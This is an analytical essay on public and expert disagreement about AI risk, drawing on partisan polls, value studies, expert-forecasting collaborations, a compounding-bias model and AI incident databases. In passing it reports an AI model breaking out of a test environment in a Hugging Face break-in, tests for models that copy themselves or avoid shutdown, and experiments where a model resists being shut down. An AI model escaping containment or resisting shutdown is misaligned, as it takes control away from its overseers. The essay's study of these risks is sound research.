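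The left and right differed more over what to do. On the left, 58 per cent wanted to pause AI development and 28 per cent wanted it to continue, while on the right 44 per cent wanted a pause and 40 per cent wanted it to continue. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, quotes Politico's finding that Trump's voters in particular wanted to stay ahead of China and other countries. Someone can think that AI might kill everyone and still oppose a pause because they expect China to carry on. They may be wrong about China, but their opposition to a pause is no sign that they have misread anything about AI.

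The same caution applies to the questions about danger. A gap in concern shows that two groups hold different opinions, but it doesn't show how either group treated the evidence. A Democrat who believes that markets usually widen inequality will expect AI to widen it too, and a Republican who doubts this about markets will also doubt it about AI. A poll doesn't test how they respond to the same new evidence. Some people may also answer out of loyalty to their side, without much believing what they say.

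Age and sex could also account for part of the gap. In the ABC poll, 65 per cent of people under 30 thought AI was bad for society, compared with 53 per cent of those aged 40 and over. In the Quinnipiac poll, 44 per cent of women and 32 per cent of men were very concerned. Young people and women are more likely to be Democrats, so the parties would differ somewhat even if politics had no effect on anyone's view of AI. The headline figures don't adjust for age or sex.

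### Whether people know their party's position

Most Americans have not yet decided which party is right about AI. In the NBC poll, 20 per cent thought Republicans would handle it better and 19 per cent thought Democrats would, while over half said neither was doing a good job or both were about the same. Bill McInturff, a Republican pollster who worked on the survey, called the issue "up for grabs". Six months later, only about half of each party's supporters told AP-NORC that their party was better equipped to deal with AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. Groups with a settled position on a question usually show more confidence than that.

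People divide by party much more when a question names politicians. In February and March the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate in 2024, would have done better than Trump on eight issues. On AI regulation, 73 per cent of Democrats and 8 per cent of Republicans said she would, a gap of 65 points. That was the smallest of the eight gaps, but those on immigration, inflation and the economy were only about ten points larger. In the same survey, 77 per cent of Democrats and 53 per cent of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, a gap of 24 points. The question about Harris probably measured opinions of Harris and Trump more than opinions of AI.

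### Before and after the summer's disclosures

If AI had become a party issue, the incidents that companies disclosed between July and September 2026 should have pushed the two parties' views apart, or at least changed one party's views more than the other's. A good test would ask similar people the same question before and after the disclosures.

In March, 55 per cent of respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, and in September 53 per cent did, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The figure had been 44 per cent in April 2025. The small change between March and September doesn't prove that the disclosures had no effect, since more worry among Democrats could have cancelled out less worry among Republicans. The question also concerns daily life, and a person could be alarmed by a break-in at Hugging Face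 without expecting her own day to get worse. In September, 73 per cent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that future AI might threaten human survival, but Quinnipiac's March release reported no such question.

The closest comparison by party uses similar questions from two different pollsters. Annenberg asked whether the government had done too little to regulate AI, and the October ABC poll asked whether it was doing enough. Between the two polls, the share who thought it was doing too little went from 77 to 80 per cent among Democrats and from 53 to 54 per cent among Republicans. These differences are small enough to be noise, and results from different pollsters are hard to compare. Still, the results do not suggest that the parties reacted in opposite ways, at least on regulation.

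Trust on AI may have shifted slightly toward the Democrats. The ABC poll found Americans about evenly split in April over which party they trusted more on the issue, but in October Democrats led by 26 to 19 per cent. Both times, about half trusted neither party.

### Leaders, presidents and values

One explanation of the growing divide is that voters follow elite cues, signals from prominent figures about their group's position. The Pulse of NH reports that Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", and he has opposed slowing development because China might gain. On the left, the senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on developing superintelligence. In the ABC poll, 80 per cent of Republicans who identified with Trump's MAGA movement approved of his handling of AI, but only 49 per cent of other Republicans did.

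But Republicans can approve of Trump's handling of AI without agreeing with him about it, and many disagree with him on regulation. Most still say that the government does too little to regulate AI. Prominent figures on the right also give conflicting cues. Common Dreams reports that Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, were both on the program of a September forum on the dangers of AI.

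Opinions of individual companies are harder to interpret. The Washington Times reports that in the Axios Harris poll of corporate reputations, OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. Nvidia, Meta and X also came to score higher among Republicans. Anthropic, a maker of AI models that entered the poll in 2026, had a gap of 1 point. Earlier that year, Trump and his defence secretary had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products because the company would not allow their use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Republicans may have ignored this quarrel, or Anthropic might otherwise have scored higher among Republicans, as the other companies did. Without an earlier score for Anthropic, the poll can't show which explanation is right.

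A second explanation is that people worry less about a powerful technology when their own party runs the government. Pew's survey of March 2025, two months after Trump returned to office, fits this well. In the survey, 54 per cent of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36 per cent of Democrats. For the European Union, the figures were 33 per cent of Republicans and 54 per cent of Democrats, so Democrats evidently didn't distrust regulators in general. This explanation doesn't require bias, because someone who doubts that the current government can control AI has good reason to worry more about AI.

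Control of the White House can't explain the whole trend. Democrats' concern rose by 15 points between 2021 and 2023, when Joe Biden, a Democrat, was president, and by only 5 points over the next two years. The change of president fits the fall in Republican concern better, but Trump's return brought new leadership and new messages from it at the same time, so the dates alone can't separate the two explanations. A future Democratic presidency would provide a better test. If control of the White House matters most, concern should then fall among Democrats and rise among Republicans.

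Cultural theory offers the remaining explanation, that people's views of AI follow from lasting values. O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2022), in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, surveyed 3,524 American adults online in the spring of 2021. They measured individualism and egalitarianism with questions adapted from Kahan and his collaborators' scales. They also measured general dislike of risk and "techno-skepticism", which is discomfort with new technology and cynicism about the people who develop it. They fitted a statistical model in which these values affect how much people expect to gain from AI, and both the values and the expected gains affect whether people want AI used, carefully managed or regulated.

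The model fitted the answers better with a direct effect of values than without one, and O'Shaughnessy and colleagues call all four values strongly predictive. Expecting to benefit from AI made people more willing to see it used but did not affect whether they wanted it governed, so their views were not based only on what they stood to gain.

Part of this result is close to circular. One item on the techno-skepticism scale was that technology "has become dangerous and unmanageable", and anyone who agrees with that is likely to say something similar about AI. The results for individualism and egalitarianism are more informative because those questions don't mention technology. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues also assumed the direction of cause, and they acknowledge that a model with the causal arrows arranged differently could fit the same data.

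The study also surveyed 425 technology workers who had just taken a graduate AI course at Georgia Tech. Only about an eighth worked directly in AI. Compared with the public, these workers were less individualistic, more egalitarian, less averse to risk and much keener on using AI, but they supported government regulation almost exactly as much. There were too few of them to fit the model separately, so their enthusiasm for AI could come from their values, training or jobs.

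Democrats' worry about AI rose sharply between 2021 and 2026. Lasting values can explain that rise only if people's associations with AI changed. An egalitarian who associated AI with better medical scans in 2021 might associate it with billionaires, data centers and the president by 2026, and so change her mind about AI without changing her values. That seems plausible, but O'Shaughnessy and colleagues surveyed people only once, so they couldn't test it.

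### How lawmakers lost their early agreement

Jacobson and colleagues studied a period when AI was not yet a party issue, at least for legislators. Between 2019 and 2022, American states considered about 150 bills on AI, some with strong support from both parties. The researchers surveyed 129 state legislators in 44 states in late 2021 and early 2022, and examined how particular AI laws passed in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois.

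Jacobson and colleagues identify four things that can divide the parties over a new subject: how people define the problem, what kind of law they propose, who joins the debate, and which existing policy field the proposal falls into. Early on, none of these was settled for AI. Supporters of a bill could bring in academics whom both parties trusted. They could also choose which policy field to place the bill in, which Jacobson and colleagues call "subsystem shopping". For example, a rule about algorithms might pass quietly as a matter of insurance pricing, when the same idea would start a fight if presented as a matter of racial justice or policing.

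That freedom shrank as AI became attached to subjects on which each party already had a position. Lobbyists became better organised, and legislators who had agreed on mild measures disagreed about stricter ones. In the October poll, the widest gap was over inequality, one of the subjects on which the parties already had positions. A party divide can form this way without voters misjudging any evidence, because they are responding to an older dispute that now includes AI.

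Jacobson and colleagues included only bills that became law, which probably makes the early years look less partisan than they were, because it excludes bills that failed over party disagreements. Only about 2 per cent of the legislators they invited answered the survey, although those who did resembled state legislators as a whole fairly closely.

Ordinary people's beliefs about AI and the economy may be sorting in a similar way. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in *Public Opinion Quarterly* for which Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and their co-authors surveyed about 6,000 adults in the United States and Canada. They asked who would gain and lose from AI, including whether it would help or replace workers and how it would affect prices. They then grouped people statistically by their pattern of answers and found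 four types.

One type of respondent expected AI to help workers and make products cheaper and better. Another expected companies to use it to replace people and save money. The optimists favoured retraining and other help in adapting, while those who felt threatened wanted laws to slow or prevent job losses. According to Dolan, these beliefs matched people's existing politics, and the researchers warn that politicians could easily exploit the division. Because the survey was taken only once, it can't show whether people took their beliefs about AI from their party or already held beliefs that suited it. It also concerned wages and prices, so it offers little evidence on whether the parties would interpret a report about an escaped AI agent differently.

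### Other countries

If being on the left naturally leads people to worry about AI, it should do so outside the United States too. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. They asked how strongly people agreed that AI requires regulation, then had them choose between pairs of invented proposals that differed in whether they prioritized safety or innovation, who would enforce the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international.

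People who saw AI as a high risk were more likely to want it regulated, but neither a person's place on the left–right scale nor trust in government made a significant difference. This analysis controlled for perceived risk, so it would hide some of the effect of ideology if being on the left made people see more risk and therefore want regulation. But Lundgren and Tallberg also directly compared how people on the left and right chose between proposals, and ideology did not shape those choices either. Overall, people were about 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first than one that put innovation first.

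The results are consistent with Hemesath and Tepe's impression that AI regulation had not become much of a partisan issue in Germany. They suggest that the American divide comes more from American politics than from left-wing or right-wing values in general. However, Lundgren and Tallberg pooled the seven countries in their analysis of ideology, and only 2,012 of the respondents were American. A gap as large as the one Annenberg found a few months later could exist among those Americans and still hardly show in the average.

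## Studies of AI experts and safety researchers

Most voters know little about how AI systems work, so some of them may well borrow their opinion from a party. Experts know far more, but they disagree at least as widely. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe at 99 per cent, while Yann LeCun, one of the best-known researchers in the field, thinks it is effectively zero.

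Knowledge alone doesn't seem to protect people from bias. In the gun-control experiments, people who were good with numbers showed about as much partisan bias as people who weren't. Experts may still do better within their own subject if they find out when they are wrong. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that experts develop reliable intuitions where there are stable patterns, plenty of practice and quick, clear feedback. Chess players and firefighters have all of these, but long-range political forecasters do not. Herd, the former bias researcher who now works on AI safety, thinks that people who predict the effects of AI are in the same position as the political forecasters.

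In the studies below, researchers mostly asked experts what they believe and looked for where they disagree, so the results are only indirect evidence about motive. None of the researchers gave experts the same data with the conclusion reversed, as Hemesath and Tepe did with the German public.

### Eight weeks of argument

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out what divides them. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran one on AI risk in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The journal *Risk Analysis* published a later version of the paper in 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

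The institute recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 who were sceptical. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, and the other two were specialists in the subject. The concerned participants were all specialists. They had been recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by others in the effective altruism movement, many of whose members regard AI as a grave danger. For eight weeks the participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The table gives each group's median answer.

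| | Sceptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, forecast at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same forecast at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI outperforms humans at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

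The gap shrank from about 25 percentage points to 20, almost entirely because the concerned group lowered its estimates. Many participants did not attribute their changes of mind to arguments they heard during the project.

Measuring the change in percentage points makes the sceptics look more stubborn than they were, because someone who starts at 0.1 per cent can double her estimate without visibly narrowing the gap. Odds are a fairer measure. The concerned group finished at odds of 1 to 4 and the sceptics at about 1 to 832. Raising the sceptics to the concerned group's 20 per cent would take evidence about 208 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. At the start, closing the gap would have taken evidence 333 times as likely. By this measure, both groups moved a little toward each other but remained very far apart.

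Motivated reasoning is one possible reason for this gap, but a bias of the size Thaler measured, equivalent to a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, could explain very little of it. If each group had one such bias, in opposite directions, the biases would make their odds differ by a factor of about 1.44.

Rosenberg and colleagues also considered whether the groups had failed to engage with or had misunderstood each other. They found moderate evidence against this, since participants worked for many hours and could summarise the opposing case well. However, a reader who commented on the published results noticed that the sceptics' summary left out the first claim in the concerned group's own account of its view, that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right, some of them unlikely.

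The institute chose participants because they disagreed strongly, so their failure to agree is weak evidence about experts with moderate views. It also put them into groups named for their opinions. Little and Nunnari found that having to argue for a side biases how people read, so spending eight weeks as a designated sceptic might also have biased how participants read.

### The cruxes and how to use them

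A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's mind about the larger dispute. Participants looked for cruxes that would mostly be settled by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could do things like copy itself without help and avoid being shut down. The sceptics had little faith in theoretical arguments for danger but said a real demonstration would make them more worried. The concerned group said that years of progress without such a finding would reassure them.

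Even so, the answer should close only about 5 per cent of the gap, or 1.2 points out of 22.7 for the median pair of participants. This is less disappointing than it sounds. For example, a concerned participant who puts the risk at 20 per cent might think the finding is 80 per cent likely. She would move to 22 per cent if testers made the finding and to 12 per cent if they did not. Weighted by their probabilities, those two figures must average 20 per cent, because someone who expects to raise her estimate should already have raised it. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.12 per cent might think the finding is only 20 per cent likely. He would rise to 0.4 per cent if testers made it and fall to 0.05 per cent if they did not.

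With these invented figures, the finding would more than triple the sceptic's estimate but leave the two people slightly further apart in percentage points. If the testers found nothing, the gap would shrink to about 12 points. A person can therefore respond strongly to evidence without the gap narrowing much. Rosenberg and colleagues add that people who disagree a lot are unlikely to find a single question that would settle much, because if they had one, they would already disagree less.

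The two groups also differed in their best cruxes, the questions whose answers would most change their views. The concerned participants' were mostly about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems harmfully seeking power. Near-term economic effects and many of the advances in ability that commentators treat as decisive mattered little to either group.

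Cruxes make motivated reasoning easier to detect than it is in ordinary debate, because the participants said in advance how they would respond to particular events. Anyone who later responds differently needs to explain why. Most of the questions resolve in 2030, but some recent events already bear on them. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 looks something like the real-world demonstration the sceptics asked for. It doesn't settle the METR question, because a model can break out of a test environment without being able to copy itself or resist shutdown. A sceptic could reasonably raise his estimate only slightly. If he had listed exactly this kind of event as a reason to worry and then found a reason to ignore it, that would be better evidence of motivated reasoning than his refusal to change his estimate in 2023. The same test applies to a concerned participant if the testers have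 found nothing by 2030.

### What separated the groups

Although their headline forecasts differed, both groups expected very powerful AI this century and gave similar chances of severe harm over a thousand years. Severe harm included extinction, a major fall in population and very low well-being. The concerned group placed the risk before 2100, while the sceptics spread it over the whole period.

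The sceptics' forecasts fit badly with the idea that they simply wanted AI to be harmless. People protecting a comforting belief would be unlikely to give a disaster a 30 per cent chance, and many of the sceptics considered even their low forecasts of existential catastrophe worryingly high. But a disaster several centuries away is easier to live with than one that might kill a person's children.

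According to Rosenberg and colleagues, the groups differed over how soon AI would far surpass humans in every relevant way, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These disagreements stemmed from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones, as humans did with large mammals on most continents.

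The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. One commenter asked whether its members reason like this about everything or only about AI, which might mean they are making an exception for an idea they are attached to. Another replied that they have little choice, because anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain step by step why it will come, while a sceptic can point out that nothing of the kind has ever happened. Both could be right, and researchers could find out by giving the same people a dispute in which past events support the worried side.

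For both groups, one highly informative crux was whether their peers would change their minds. Following well-informed colleagues can be sensible, because their change of mind is evidence, but it can also be conformity, and a person may not know which she is doing.

### Familiarity with safety research

Field's simpler explanation for the disagreement is that many experts have never studied the arguments that AI is dangerous. He surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. They rated how well they knew technical terms and how much they agreed with nine statements about AI.

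Respondents who thought that catastrophic risks are overstated were more likely to think that future AIs will have no goals of their own and that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Others expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and thought that researchers should worry about catastrophe. Field describes these as two distinct worldviews, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an agent people might not be able to control. However, he counted two beliefs as linked if their correlation was at least 0.25, which is fairly weak. Correlated beliefs also don't prove that people fall into two camps, since most could be somewhere in between.

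In the survey, 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them agreed with both statements. The two statements are compatible, since a danger can be exaggerated and still deserve attention, but agreeing with both doesn't fit neatly into either worldview.

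Experts who knew the vocabulary of AI safety worried more. One such term was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Field writes in the abstract that only 21 per cent of the experts had heard of it, but that is mistakenly the share who said they knew it well or fairly well. Another 63 per cent had never heard of it or had only heard of it, and the remaining 16 per cent or so knew a little about it. The term was therefore unfamiliar to most of them, but less so than the abstract implies.

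The link between familiarity and worry is modest. Knowing about instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with thinking that the risks are overstated, accounting for about 5 per cent of the variation in that opinion. Among those familiar with the term "scalable oversight", which means methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, only 15 per cent thought we could always turn AI off, against 41 per cent of the rest. This difference looks more substantial, but the familiar group had only about 20 to 25 members.

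Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it. The survey can't show this, because people who are already worried have a reason to read about AI safety, while those who find the basic idea implausible have a reason to stop early. Safety researchers usually choose the work because they think the danger is real, so their concern doesn't tell us how studying the subject would affect someone else's views.

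The sample adds to this problem. Field emailed the survey to 1,090 people, mostly researchers with papers at the NeurIPS machine learning conference, and about 10 per cent replied. People interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply. His occupation figures are consistent with eight safety researchers among the 86 people who answered that question, but the average ratings he reports for safety researchers are consistent with only seven. Most of these safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship Field was on when he carried out the survey.

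If ignorance were the main obstacle to concern about AI risk, reading about it should raise concern. Field randomly assigned participants one of four short texts: an essay on alignment by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, an older warning about technology by Bill Joy, a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a *Wired* article that did not mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly overall, but not by enough to establish that the texts had any effect. Field thinks participants may have been defensive, but only 87 remained by that stage, so each text had about 22 readers, too few to detect anything but a large change. One participant objected that a text contained "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events", which either a motivated or a fair-minded reader might write.

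Those who thought we should build artificial general intelligence soon tended to agree that we could always turn AI off, averaging 3.4 on a five-point scale, while those who thought we should never build it averaged 1.8. This result looks the most like motivated reasoning, because each group may have adopted the technical belief that supports its preference. But the preference may well follow from the belief, since a person who thinks the off switch will work has a good reason to want the technology sooner.

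### Where the arguments part

Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, studied people's public arguments instead of survey responses. They used AI models to analyse 463 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast, in which researchers, executives and writers talk for two or three hours. The models broke each argument about AI into a conclusion and its supporting premises, including unstated ones. They sorted the premises into five kinds: facts, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, definitions and moral judgments. Then they paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones and looked for the first point where the reasoning diverged.

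On existential risk, the models identified a real disagreement in 1,072 of 1,118 pairs. The arguments first diverged over cause and effect in about 37 per cent of cases, over a forecast in 27 per cent, and over morals in about 1 per cent. On jobs, 59 per cent of the disagreements began with cause and effect and none with morals, although that analysis compared only seven optimistic conclusions with six pessimistic ones.

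LeCun, for example, argues that human-level AI will arrive gradually, that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate, and that engineers will make AI safe by steady improvement, as they did with jet engines. Yampolskiy thinks that nobody can adequately control a superintelligent system. Truong and colleagues see the whole debate on existential risk as divided in the same way, between people who treat AI as something its makers design and people who expect it to develop properties its makers can't foresee.

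That is close to Field's division between tools and agents, and to the disagreement in the adversarial collaboration over how often AI systems will develop dangerous goals. The three studies used different methods and mostly different people, so their similar findings are fairly good evidence of what the dispute is about. Many experts seem to disagree about how advanced AI will behave, and would still disagree if they shared the same values.

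The figure for values is less secure. In a September 2026 revision, which covered more episodes and used newer AI models, values accounted for 11.1 per cent of the disagreements on existential risk, cause and effect for 40.1 per cent and forecasts for 25.7 per cent. Truong and colleagues also acknowledge that AI models tend to overstate the role of causal beliefs when diagnosing a conflict, and causal beliefs are the kind that Truong and colleagues found to matter most. For the June 2026 version, two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation, but they compared the arguments with summaries also written by AI.

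Truong and colleagues make no claim about why speakers hold their premises. They assume only that speakers are trying to be coherent, and allow that some may be insincere. Their study therefore can't count against motivated reasoning. The justifications Kunda described would themselves consist of facts, forecasts and causal claims. On a podcast, someone who wished AI to be safe would argue that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, rather than state the wish.

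### Whether small biases add up

Herd makes the most detailed case that people who work on AI risk, himself included, are prone to motivated reasoning. He thinks that valuing the truth helps them resist it but doesn't make them immune. A thought that might force a researcher to rework many of her beliefs is unpleasant, so her attention moves elsewhere before she has properly considered it. She also cares what her colleagues think. These motives could lead researchers to either underestimate or overestimate the risk, since they may look forward to a bright future, feel attached to a theory, or see themselves as the ones brave enough to face disaster.

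Experiments usually find modest biases, often around 10 per cent. Herd argues that these compound into a much larger bias, because a person forming an opinion on a complicated subject can be biased in how she frames it, what she chooses to read, how she judges what she reads and what she later remembers. The people she trusts have their own biases at the same stages. Herd gives each stage a factor, similar to a likelihood ratio, and multiplies the factors. He then reduces the product somewhat, since the biases won't all push in one direction. He calls the figures very rough.

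| | Framing the question | Selecting evidence | Judging evidence | Remembering evidence | The same four stages in trusted people | Where a belief that should be 50% ends up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very careful thinker | 1.05 | 1.1 | 1.06 | 1.02 | 1.25 | 58% |
| Careful about what to read | 1.25 | 1.1 | 1.12 | 1.1 | 1.69 | 69% |
| Typical thinker | 1.25 | 1.9 | 1.12 | 1.1 | 3.08 | 86% |
| Motivated, in an echo chamber | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 10.08 | 97% |

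Small factors do multiply into large ones, so Herd's estimate depends on whether the factors are accurate. Herd based the factors for selecting, judging and remembering on experiments. For a typical thinker, those three alone would move a belief from 50 to 70 per cent. The further rise to 86 per cent depends on guesses about framing and the influence of other people.

Most of the rise from 50 to 70 per cent comes from selection, and the factor of 1.9 used for it is doubtful. That factor comes from a finding that the odds of choosing a congenial article are about 1.9 times the odds of choosing an uncongenial one, but a reader's odds of believing the claim need not rise by the same factor. Someone who reads ten articles at this rate will read about three more on her own side than on the other. If each article is weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 1.1, her odds are biased by a factor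 of about 1.3. If each has a ratio of 1.5, the factor is 3.5. She could also notice that she has read mostly one side and allow for it. Experts, as Herd recognises, already know most of the important arguments, so selection may matter less for them. Without selection, the factors for judging and remembering would take a belief from 50 to only 55 per cent, and several experiments found no bias in memory.

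Framing may matter more than Herd's number for it implies. He compares two estimates of the risk. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith listed six things that must all happen for AI to cause a disaster, and arrived at about 5 per cent. Nate Soares, a researcher who is very pessimistic about AI, listed things that must all go right for humanity to avoid one, and put the risk above 90 per cent. Suppose someone cautiously gives each of six steps a 60 per cent chance. If disaster requires all six, its probability is about 5 per cent. If survival requires all six, the probability of disaster is about 95 per cent. A person who wanted either answer could get it by choosing the list, without assigning an unreasonable number to any step, but a person with no preference could reach the same answer by happening to read that list first.

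In the adversarial collaboration, the two groups' odds differed by a factor of 208. Under Herd's model, opposite biases would account for a factor of about 5 if both groups were careful about what they read. They would account for about 44 if the groups were typical thinkers, which is most of the gap on a logarithmic scale, and about 2,000 if they were in echo chambers, which is nearly ten times the actual difference. Under the model, bias could therefore be a minor influence or more than the whole explanation, depending on which category a critic chooses for people he disagrees with.

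A proper test would follow people from choosing what to read to stating a conclusion weeks later, and compare the total bias with the bias at each step. Herd says no study has measured the total. He also describes how opinions can cluster without anyone wanting a particular conclusion. If one expert adopts a respected colleague's view, and a newcomer then counts both as independent support, she has counted the colleague twice. The participants in the adversarial collaboration, who regarded their peers' changes of mind as highly informative, would be vulnerable to this error.

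### What experts stand to gain and lose

An employee who owns shares in an AI company may lose a lot of money if governments decide that its products are too dangerous to sell. A safety researcher depends on grants and jobs that exist because funders take the danger seriously, and may not want to learn that ten years of warnings were wasted. Academics who have called the danger science fiction have reputations to protect, and so do superforecasters, whose standing depends on not being carried away by dramatic stories.

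Each of them also has something to gain from the opposite conclusion. The employee doesn't want to help cause a catastrophe, and the safety researcher would like to live a long life and see what AI can do for medicine. An academic critic who changed his mind early could become influential on the other side. It is therefore hard to predict someone's beliefs from their interests.

A commenter on Rosenberg and colleagues' results argued that the safety researchers had more at stake than the superforecasters. In this view, the researchers may be among the most important people in history if they are right, and stories of doom and salvation have always given people a sense of meaning. A superforecaster loses hardly anything by admitting that the risk is 2 or 3 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent. This account of the motives is plausible, but the study gives it little support. The concerned group,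 who supposedly had more to lose, changed their forecasts slightly more than the sceptics did, in both percentage points and odds.

The evidence on company staff is just as mixed. In the podcast analysis, executives were somewhat less likely than academics to make pessimistic arguments about AI, though the difference was only marginally significant, and no more likely to make optimistic ones. In Field's survey, industry respondents were the group most inclined to call catastrophic risks overstated, but also the group least inclined to say that safety work wastes time. The second result would be surprising if they were defending their employers' interests. The survey had only 14 industry respondents, so both results are weak evidence.

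If better studies did show that a group's interests affect its opinions, that would be a reason to give its members' word less weight. For example, a researcher with no stake might call an AI system dangerous 90 per cent of the time if it were dangerous and 10 per cent of the time if it were safe. Her warning would have a likelihood ratio of 9. A researcher who has built her career on such warnings might be just as likely to flag a dangerous system, but also call a safe one dangerous 60 per cent of the time. Her warning would have a ratio of 1.5, which makes it weak evidence of danger. It would be evidence of safety only if she were more likely to raise the alarm about safe systems than about dangerous ones, which is hard to believe.

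A researcher's arguments can be judged separately from her motives. If she publishes an experiment in which a model resists being shut down, other people can rerun it. If she makes a logical mistake, a critic can point it out without mentioning her salary. Motives matter most when there is nothing to check, as with a forecast for 2100 that is published as a bare number and rests on its author's judgment. A reader who discounts the concerned group's forecast of 20 per cent because of who made it should be prepared to discount the sceptics' 0.12 per cent for the same reason.

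## What AI incident records leave open to interpretation

Records of AI incidents, events in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did, settle fewer arguments than one might hope. A car crash or a break-in has already happened, whereas nobody can check a forecast for 2100 yet, but somebody still has to decide what counts as an incident and what to divide the count by. That denominator, the number of miles driven, uses or test runs, turns the count into a rate, and often nobody has published it.

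### How a news story becomes an incident

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, and its editors decide what to accept. Most of the material comes from news and trade media, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025). The editors group reports about the same event under one numbered incident. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives the working definition of an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is "implicated".

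Because the database counts "alleged" harm and "near harm", it includes unconfirmed events and near misses, such as Uber's self-driving cars running red lights. This is sensible for a database that, like aviation's records, aims to stop failures from recurring. Someone trying to measure how much harm AI has done could argue that these events inflate the total, or that the total is too low because most harm never reaches a newspaper. Both objections are fair, and a reader can easily remember only one of them.

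It is also unclear what counts as one incident. Dutch authorities wrongly accused families of benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. An editor could record this as one incident or as one for each family. Chatbots raise the same problem, since even a rare error can affect thousands of users in much the same way. Paeth and colleagues describe a category of "variants" for repeats of a known incident with the same cause and the same system. An editor who files a hundred similar failures as variants will report a much lower total than one who counts each as a separate incident.

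The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs an AI incident monitor that uses AI models for most of the classification. According to OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news-tracking service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then label each AI-related event as an incident if harm occurred, a hazard if harm could plausibly have followed, or neither. They also label each article, and the majority label determines the event's final classification. If the models label two of the three articles about an "incident" as reports of a hazard, the event becomes a hazard. Whether the monitor records that harm occurred can therefore depend on how most journalists wrote the story.

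Articles that appear more than four days after an event are likely to enter the OECD's AI incident monitor as a separate event, so a story that stays in the news may count twice. The OECD does not check the reports and says they probably cover only some of the incidents and hazards that occur. Its description of the monitor gives the average number of new incidents and hazards as about 10 a day in one place and 30 in another, or roughly 3,700 and 11,000 a year.

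A record built from news can miss many incidents, even fatal ones. *News Coverage of Older Drivers' Fatal Car Crashes* compared police records of 12,987 fatal crashes in Japan with coverage in two national newspapers. One had reported 45 per cent of the crashes and the other 22 per cent. Both were more likely to report crashes caused by drivers under 30 than by drivers over 70. Biased chatbots and faulty benefit decisions are much harder to notice than a death on the road, so the news probably misses more of them. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) concludes that a database's count is probably a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm, even if it counts some incidents twice.

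### Why the count rises

The AI Incident Database held more than 300 incidents in late 2022, according to *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022), and more than 750 by September 2024. A rival collection, AIAAIC, which also covers controversies such as misleading marketing, had 1,009 incidents and 411 "issues" that same month, as *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) reports. These are running totals, so they can only go up. Even the number of new incidents each year mixes together three things:

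recorded incidents = uses of AI × harms per use × share of harms that someone records

If people use AI three times as much as before and journalists, now more interested in the subject, record twice the share of harms, the number of recorded incidents will rise sixfold even if AI is as safe per use as it was. It will rise threefold if AI has become twice as safe. An optimist can point out that neither increase shows AI getting worse, though total harm has tripled in the first case. Someone deciding whether to use a product needs the rate of harm per use, while a government deciding how many inspectors to hire needs the total.

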